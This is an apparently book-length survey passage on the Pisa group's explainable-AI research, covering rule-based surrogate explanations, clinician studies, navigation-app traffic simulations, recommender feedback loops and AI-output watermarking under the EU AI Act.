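A regulator who wants to know how a bank treats everyone cannot read thousands of separate explanations. Pedreschi and his co-authors had planned for this in 2018: explain many individual cases first, then combine similar explanations into general ones. Suppose one rule refuses customers with a credit balance up to 200 and a checking balance up to 300, and another reverses the two limits. Both are instances of a single rule:

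credit balance ≤ a and checking balance ≤ 500 − a, for some a between 200 and 300

The combined rule is shorter, but it also covers a customer with 250 in each account, whom neither original rule covered. Any such step therefore needs checking against the black box.

Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021) turned the plan into a working method in *GLocalX*. Mattia Setzu was then a doctoral student at Pisa. GLocalX starts with local rules, such as those from LORE, and repeatedly merges the most similar ones until a small set describes the whole model. Where rules overlap but lead to different decisions, it narrows them. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023), by other researchers, cites GLocalX and proposes explanations for groups of observations, instead of for one case or the entire model.

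Explanations of a whole model can also help an attacker. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a person's record was in the training data. If the data came from a cancer clinic, finding that it was reveals a diagnosis. A surrogate gives the attacker a second model to probe, and a rule that fits only one real patient can identify that patient, just as a unique trajectory can identify a driver. In 2022, Francesca Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti evaluated this risk for global surrogates. LORE builds its trees from artificial cases instead of real records, but this does not guarantee privacy, because the decisions on those cases still come from a model trained on real people's data.

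Naretto, Monreale and others later adapted local-to-global rules to federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their records. Federated learning reduces data sharing but does not by itself prevent membership inference.

### Patients instead of applicants

LORE works on tables, but hospital records are sequences of visits, each with its own list of diagnoses. This was one of the gaps in the 2018 survey. Panigutti, Alan Perotti and Pedreschi addressed it in 2020 with Doctor XAI, which they tested on a neural network that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit.

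Doctor XAI uses a medical ontology, a catalogue in which related diseases share a branch, to create plausible artificial patients. Changing diagnoses at random would produce implausible ones, for instance by deleting one of someone's diabetes codes and leaving the others. The method first finds real patients whose histories resemble that of the patient in question, counting two heart conditions as more alike than a heart condition and a fracture. It then creates artificial patients by removing related diagnoses together, runs the black box on them, and trains a decision tree on the results, as LORE does. Since a tree cannot take a sequence as input, the method converts each history into a table that gives recent diagnoses more weight. Because the ontology is only a hierarchy, it does not cover medical links between diseases on different branches.

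*FairLens* (2020), by Panigutti, Pedreschi and others, uses explanations to find groups of patients for whom a clinical model performs poorly. It divides patients by characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and insurance, and compares the model's performance across the groups. For a group with unusual errors, it shows which conditions the model diagnoses too often or too rarely, and which parts of the patients' histories most often led to the mistakes. In one example, the model overdiagnosed mood disorders. The discrimination measures of 2008 compared how often groups got a bad decision, whereas FairLens compares how often the model is wrong about them. This suits medicine better, because a higher rate of diagnosis may reflect a higher rate of disease. A doctor still has to judge whether an error pattern is unfair, and the researchers had not yet tried the method on other models.

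### One surrogate for everyone

In *Explanations Go Linear* (2025), Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, including Pedreschi and Giannotti, criticised local surrogates, among them the group's own LORE, for instability, sensitivity to settings, slowness and misleading results. They blamed mainly the artificial neighbours these methods use. Their alternative, ILLUME, trains once on the whole dataset instead of building a new model for each case.

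ILLUME combines a single surrogate with a translation that differs from person to person. A neural network produces a set of weights W for each applicant, which turn the original features into a few new ones. The surrogate then gives each new feature a weight β that is the same for everyone. The importance of an original feature is the sum of these products:

importance of feature j = β₁ × Wⱼ₁ + β₂ × Wⱼ₂ + …

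Suppose β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 1, and an applicant called Alice has weights of −0.3 and 0.4 for age. The importance of her age is then 2 × (−0.3) + 1 × 0.4 = −0.2. If her weights for income are 0.4 and 0, its importance is 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0 = 0.8. Another applicant would have different weights, so the same surrogate would give a different explanation. If the surrogate is a decision tree, ILLUME produces rules instead.

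Piaggesi and his co-authors tested ILLUME on artificial classifiers whose decision logic they knew. With four features, ILLUME's importance scores had a correctness of 0.588, against 0.420 for LIME and 0.303 for SHAP. With 64 features, of which 48 were irrelevant, correctness fell to 0.077 for ILLUME, 0.054 for LIME and 0.030 for SHAP, too low for any of them to be much use on data like that.

The surrogate also predicted the classifier's decision correctly in only 87.6% of cases with four features and 73.3% with 64. When the surrogate is wrong, ILLUME uses the explanation from the most similar correctly predicted case with the same decision. The researchers call this "perfect fidelity", but with 64 features more than a quarter of people would receive an explanation worked out for someone else.

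### Language models as explainers

Monreale's recent work adds a language model so that doctors can read explanations in ordinary prose and ask questions. In *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues combined a random forest that predicts diabetes with LIME's feature weights and a language model. The language model looks up passages in a medical reference collection before it answers, which is meant to reduce invented claims and lets doctors check the sources.

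In their test, the language model also made its own prediction from the patient's data. The system showed the explanation only if the language model and the random forest agreed, which happened 82% of the time. The random forest was right in 75% of cases and the language model in 71%. Both were therefore right about 64% of the time and both wrong about 18%, so roughly one in five of the explanations shown supported a wrong prediction.

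The language model and the random forest could also give the same answer for different reasons, because the language model wrote its explanations without seeing the forest's prediction or LIME's weights. In one published example, the language model correctly diagnosed diabetes, but its reasoning was wrong. Its explanation was that the patient's glucose level of 187 was far above the range for prediabetes, which it gave as 110 to 125. That range is for fasting patients, and the glucose values in this dataset come from a test two hours after a sugary drink, for which the usual diabetes threshold is 200.

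Mannocci and colleagues call their results preliminary. They used Mixtral, a general-purpose model from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence of what current language models could do. They also warn that sending patient data to a company's closed model could breach confidentiality, and suggest running models locally.

### Explain the black box or avoid it?

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejected the use of explained black boxes for high-stakes decisions. She argued that an explanation that matches a black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and that nobody affected can tell which cases those are. If the explanation matched every time, it could replace the black box. She also disputed that readable models have to be less accurate, especially on tables of meaningful features such as age or income.

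LORE's high fidelity near a single case weakens the first objection, but the failed counterfactuals of 2018 are the kind of error she had in mind. The group's main reply, which it gave with the stable version of LORE, was that research on readable models was promising but still at an early stage, while opaque systems were already in use. That is convincing for an auditor or a court, who have to deal with whatever model a company has chosen, but much less so for the company, which could have chosen another.

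Some of the group's results support Rudin's argument. The tests in *GLocalX* showed that a model can often be both accurate and understandable, even with complex data. If a short list of rules performs as well as the black box, a bank could use the rules instead, but it would have to check them against real outcomes as well as against the old model. *Faithful to What?* (2025) makes the general point that a surrogate can closely reproduce a network's outputs and still miss the patterns that make the network's predictions useful. This matters a great deal if the surrogate will make future decisions, but hardly at all to a refused applicant, who wants to know what the bank's model did, right or wrong.

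Guidotti's MIMOSA project on readable models has moved the group closer to Rudin's position, but the diabetes system has not. Mannocci and his co-authors cite Rudin on the dangers of opaque models, yet they kept the random forest for a dataset with only eight features and did not test whether a model that doctors can read directly would have done as well.

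## Studying the people who use AI: clinicians, drivers and readers, 2020–2026

A computer can calculate the fidelity and stability of an explanation without anyone reading it, but finding out whether the explanation helps doctors requires studying them. Panigutti did this by testing Doctor XAI, her explanation method for hospital records, with healthcare workers.

### Clinicians and the weight of advice

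For *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) recruited 31 people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. They kept 28 for the analysis: five doctors, 20 nurses and three others. Each participant read a patient's history and estimated, from 0 to 100%, the chance that the patient would soon have a heart attack. They then saw an AI system's prediction and gave a second estimate. Everyone did this for two similar patients, once with only the prediction and once with an explanation as well, which highlighted the diagnoses behind the prediction.

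The researchers measured how far the prediction moved each person:

weight of advice = |second estimate − first estimate| ÷ |AI's prediction − first estimate|

The system predicted a heart attack in every case, which counted as an estimate of 100%. A nurse who raised her estimate from 40% to 60% moved 20 of the 60 points towards the prediction, so her weight of advice was 0.33. A score of 0 meant that someone had ignored the system, and 1 meant that they had fully adopted its prediction.

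With the prediction alone, the median was 0, so at least half of the participants did not change their estimates. With the explanation, it was 0.31, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.002). Yet participants did not report significantly more trust in the system when it provided an explanation, more confidence in their second estimate or a stronger wish to use the system. With only 28 people, the experiment could easily have missed modest differences in these responses. Many participants also disliked the explanation. One doctor expected it to make the decision easier but found it a "lengthy and arduous process".

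The explanation therefore influenced people who had a low opinion of it. It may have given them useful information, or it may have persuaded them only because it looked like a reason. The experiment cannot separate the two, because the researchers used only patients for whom the AI system was right, and any shift towards its prediction brought people closer to the correct answer. If the prediction had been wrong, the same shift would have been automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Panigutti and her co-authors raised this possibility.

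The study included only five doctors, too few to represent the profession, and nobody's health depended on the answers. The formula ignores the direction of a change, so a nurse whose estimate fell from 40% to 20% would also score 0.33. The study is reasonable evidence that explanations can change clinicians' estimates, but not that they improve diagnosis.

In *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, published in December 2023, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues reported results for 41 participants, 11 of them doctors. The medians were 0.33 with the explanation and 0.12 without. The sample appears to include the 28 participants from the first experiment, so the result extends that experiment rather than independently replicating it.

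The team also used the participants' comments to redesign the interface. Clinicians had complained about clutter and the numerical codes that hospitals use for diseases. The new version opens with a list of patients and their risk, and gives an explanation only when the doctor asks for one. The doctor first sees a plain sentence, then a timeline of the relevant diagnoses, and finally the full history, where the codes appear. A program writes these sentences by translating the conditions in Doctor XAI's decision tree. For example, a value below 0.5 for a disease becomes "was not diagnosed in the last visit".

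Several clinicians had also asked how reliable the prediction was, but the designers could not show this because the AI system gave no measure of its own uncertainty. Ten members of the team, none with a medical background, found the new interface easier to use than the old one. Clinicians' comments shaped the redesign, but clinicians did not test the result. Rinzivillo had given technical support for the 2022 experiment and co-wrote the 2023 article with six others.

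### What the AI Act asks of explanations

By then the EU was negotiating the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The proposal required providers of high-risk systems, including many medical ones, to design them so that users could interpret the output and oversee the system. Some commentators concluded that companies would have to replace black boxes with readable models, while others thought adding an explanation method might be enough.

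Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) argued in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* that the proposed Act relied on transparency, including documentation, and on human oversight, without banning black boxes or requiring explainable AI. Explanation methods could help with both, they argued, but had too many technical limitations to be legally required. Panigutti's own experiment supports this caution. An explanation that makes people follow correct advice more closely helps with oversight only if it also helps them notice incorrect advice, and nobody had tested that with Doctor XAI.

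The final act of 2024 went a step further than the text she had analysed, and gave people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions about them. In June 2026, however, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that postponed the regime for high-risk systems, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains in *You talkin' to me?*

### Drivers who follow the same advice

A clinician's decision mostly affects one patient, but a driver who follows a navigation app also affects everyone else on the road. In 2017 apps repeatedly directed drivers through the narrow, hilly streets of Leonia, New Jersey, until the police closed dozens of streets to non-residents at rush hour. Pappalardo, Böhm and colleagues gave this example in *Human Mobility, AI assistants, and urban emissions*, a 2023 summary of their research on traffic.

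Their group had begun with a simulation of Milan. In *How routing strategies impact urban emissions*, Cornacchia, Bohm and colleagues (2022) used routes from TomTom and OpenStreetMap and varied the share of drivers who followed them. Carbon dioxide emissions were highest when everybody or nobody followed the app, and lower when about half did and the others took somewhat random routes. The simpler 2023 summary does not quite match this result. In it, emissions rise as more drivers follow the app, so they would be lowest in a city without apps.

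Giuliano Cornacchia, then a doctoral student at Pisa, continued the work with Pedreschi, Nanni and Pappalardo on a larger scale. For *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They divided each city into one-kilometre squares and used GPS records from private cars to estimate how many trips people made between each pair of squares. They requested a route for every trip from six services: Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom, including one designed to save fuel.

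In each run, a random share of the cars followed the app, from none to all in steps of 10%. The other drivers took the route they thought was fastest, but the simulator multiplied the expected travel time on each road by a random number between 1 and 5, so a driver might think a two-minute road would take ten. The simulator then moved all the cars through junctions, traffic lights and queues, and calculated their emissions from speed and acceleration.

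As more drivers followed an app, cars used fewer roads overall. The researchers measured this by counting the road segments that at least one car used. The table compares a city where nobody uses an app with one where everybody uses the same app, and the last column refers to heavy traffic.

| City | Fall in road segments used | Share of emissions on main roads | Emissions per car |
|---|---|---|---|
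| Florence | 12–14% | From 18% to 36% | Lowest when 70–80% of drivers follow the app |
| Milan | 4–7% | From 10% to 26% | 19–22% lower at full use with Google Maps and TomTom |
| Rome | 10–14% | From 26% to 34% | Lowest at 20–70%, depending on the app; up to 9% higher at full use |

The main roads make up only about 6% of the network, so people who live beside them would bear much of the extra pollution. TomTom's fuel-saving routes produced the same general pattern as the others, because a route that saves fuel for one driver stops saving it when the app sends everybody there.

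Tests in an artificial city with a plain grid of streets help to explain why. When all the cars made the same trip across the grid, emissions kept falling as more drivers took the fastest route, even though this concentrated the cars on fewer roads. When the researchers added a second stream of cars crossing the first in the middle, the fall in emissions levelled off, because the concentrated streams got in each other's way.

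Rome differs from Florence for a similar reason. In Rome, the apps sent cars to major roads that were already busy, while in Florence they sent cars to a major road that still had room.

The finding that drivers converge on fewer roads is fairly secure, since it appeared in all three cities, with all six services and on the grid. The effect on emissions is much less certain. In Milan, TomTom's routes reduced emissions by about a fifth even when everybody followed them, whereas in the 2022 simulation of the same city, full use was among the worst cases. In Google's own simulation of Salt Lake City, its routes reduced travel time by 6.5% and emissions by 1.7%.

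The estimated savings from the apps depend heavily on what Cornacchia and his co-authors assumed about drivers without an app. If real drivers know their city better than the simulated ones, the apps save less than estimated. The researchers got consistent results with smaller and larger errors, but they could not compare the simulated drivers with those in a real city where nobody used an app, because no such city was available.

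Cornacchia and colleagues also requested routes based on typical traffic, not live conditions, so the simulated apps could not steer cars around a jam as it formed. They think their results probably understate the real effect, because apps and drivers continually react to each other. But that reaction could also make the effect smaller, if an app spreads drivers out once a road fills up. A company could test this on real streets, but it would see only its own users and could never repeat the same morning's traffic.

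### Human-AI coevolution

Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues address the reaction missing from the traffic simulation in *Human-AI Coevolution*, first posted in 2023 and published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. They define coevolution as a process in which humans and algorithms continuously influence each other. Their main example is the recommender, a system that suggests products, posts, routes or other content. People's choices become its training data, its suggestions influence their next choices, and those choices train the next version.

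Suppose 1,000 customers a month each buy one of two novels from an online bookshop, and they like both equally. One month, by chance, the shop sells 510 copies of novel A and 490 of novel B. A recommender trained on these sales suggests A. The next month, 100 customers buy A because of the suggestion and the other 900 split evenly, so A sells 550 copies and B 450. The shop retrains the recommender, which now ranks A higher and shows it to more people. This time 300 customers follow the suggestion and 700 split evenly, so A sells 650 copies and B 350. A's lead has grown from 20 copies to 300 in two rounds, although nobody's taste has changed.

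This loop is harder to detect than ordinary bias in a model. If a bank's classifier unfairly rejects applicants from a minority, an auditor can find the fault by testing the classifier on a fixed set of cases. An auditor who checked the bookshop's original sales would find almost nothing wrong, and the recommender would look accurate, because it predicts that A will outsell B and A does. To see the loop, the auditor would need a group of customers who received no suggestions.

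Bias and feedback can also reinforce each other. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation by Danielle Ensign and others in which a program sends police to the districts where it predicts the most crime. Officers find more crime where they patrol, and the program learns from their reports and sends them back to the same places. Eventually its estimate of where crime happens no longer resembles the historical record. Ensign and her co-authors largely corrected this by giving less weight to crimes discovered in districts the program had already chosen.

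Pedreschi and his co-authors cite a theoretical study in which a recommender that predicted people's preferences perfectly narrowed their interests fastest. Some randomness in people's choices and a larger supply of items slowed the narrowing.

Outsiders can rarely study such loops on real platforms because they need records of what the platform recommended to each person, how the person responded and when the company retrained the system on those responses. Companies own these records and seldom release them. Pedreschi and colleagues hope that the EU's Digital Services Act will give approved researchers some access, and they propose software interfaces that would let outsiders run experiments with control groups. Researchers could then measure, for example, the variety of products people buy after each round of retraining. Pedreschi and colleagues also call on governments to promote such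 assessments, as they do for pollution and drug side effects.

Pedreschi and his co-authors go further in their political proposal, which adapts Marx to ask who owns the "means of recommendation" and calls for spreading ownership across many smaller companies. That could reduce the power of any one platform, but it wouldn't remove feedback loops, since even a small bookshop that trains its recommender on its own sales has one.

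For now, most tests are simulations. In 2025 Giovanni Mauro, Marco Minici and Pappalardo modelled apps that recommend places to visit, and retrained the recommenders on the resulting visits. Individuals went to a wider variety of places, but visits overall became more concentrated on a few popular ones. Both can happen if an app recommends the same new restaurants to everyone. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) examines the effects of feedback loops in recommenders more generally. Results in the field still often contradict each other because researchers use different data and methods, according to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024). Controlled experiments are also difficult because people who receive recommendations influence those who do not.

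### Marking what AI has written

Language models also create a feedback loop, because developers train them on text from the web, and more and more of that text comes from language models. Pedreschi and colleagues cite studies in which models fine-tuned on machine-written text lost linguistic variety. A reliable way to recognise such text would help developers filter it out and help readers know when they are reading it.

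In 2023 Alistair Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand and a co-author of the coevolution article, proposed with Pedreschi and others that a company should have to demonstrate a reliable way to detect a generative model's output before releasing the model to the public. The company would also have to offer a free tool that anyone could use to check whether a text or picture came from the model.

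One common method for text is a watermark. A secret key divides the vocabulary in two at each step, and the model slightly favours words from one half. Ordinary writing uses the favoured half about 50% of the time. If the model uses it 70% of the time, a 200-word passage contains about 140 favoured words instead of 100, which would almost never happen by chance. A 20-word passage would contain about 14 instead of 10, but about 6% of human passages of that length would also contain at least 14. Short texts are therefore hard to classify, and rewriting a longer one can remove the signal.

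Article 50 of the AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The output must also be detectable as artificial, as far as technically feasible. These requirements are weaker than the 2023 proposal because the article itself does not make a public detection tool a condition of release.

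The organisations that use these systems have a separate duty to label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can publish an AI-drafted article without a label if an editor has checked it.

On 10 June 2026 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, with practical steps for meeting these duties (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Pedreschi was a vice-chair of the first working group, which dealt with the providers' side, and Virginia Morini assisted him. The two had already worked with Knott on a 2021 report about studying the effects of social media recommenders. Pedreschi therefore helped work out how companies should carry out an idea close to one he had proposed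 in 2023, when many others were also calling for watermarks.

The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must still obey Article 50, though it can choose other means. The law firm Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that by August Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its model Claude, and that experts were rejecting claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

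Marks and labels offer limited protection against deliberate deception. Someone running a modified model on their own computer can leave out the watermark, so a missing mark does not prove that a person wrote the text. A label also does not show whether the content is true. Kovalchuk (2026) argues in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that the rules can improve transparency and accountability but cannot by themselves deal with wider threats to European democracies, such as foreign interference.

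The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. That date has passed, so the marking duty now covers both old and new systems. Content in circulation before August needs no mark, although the Commission recommends adding one where technically feasible, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.
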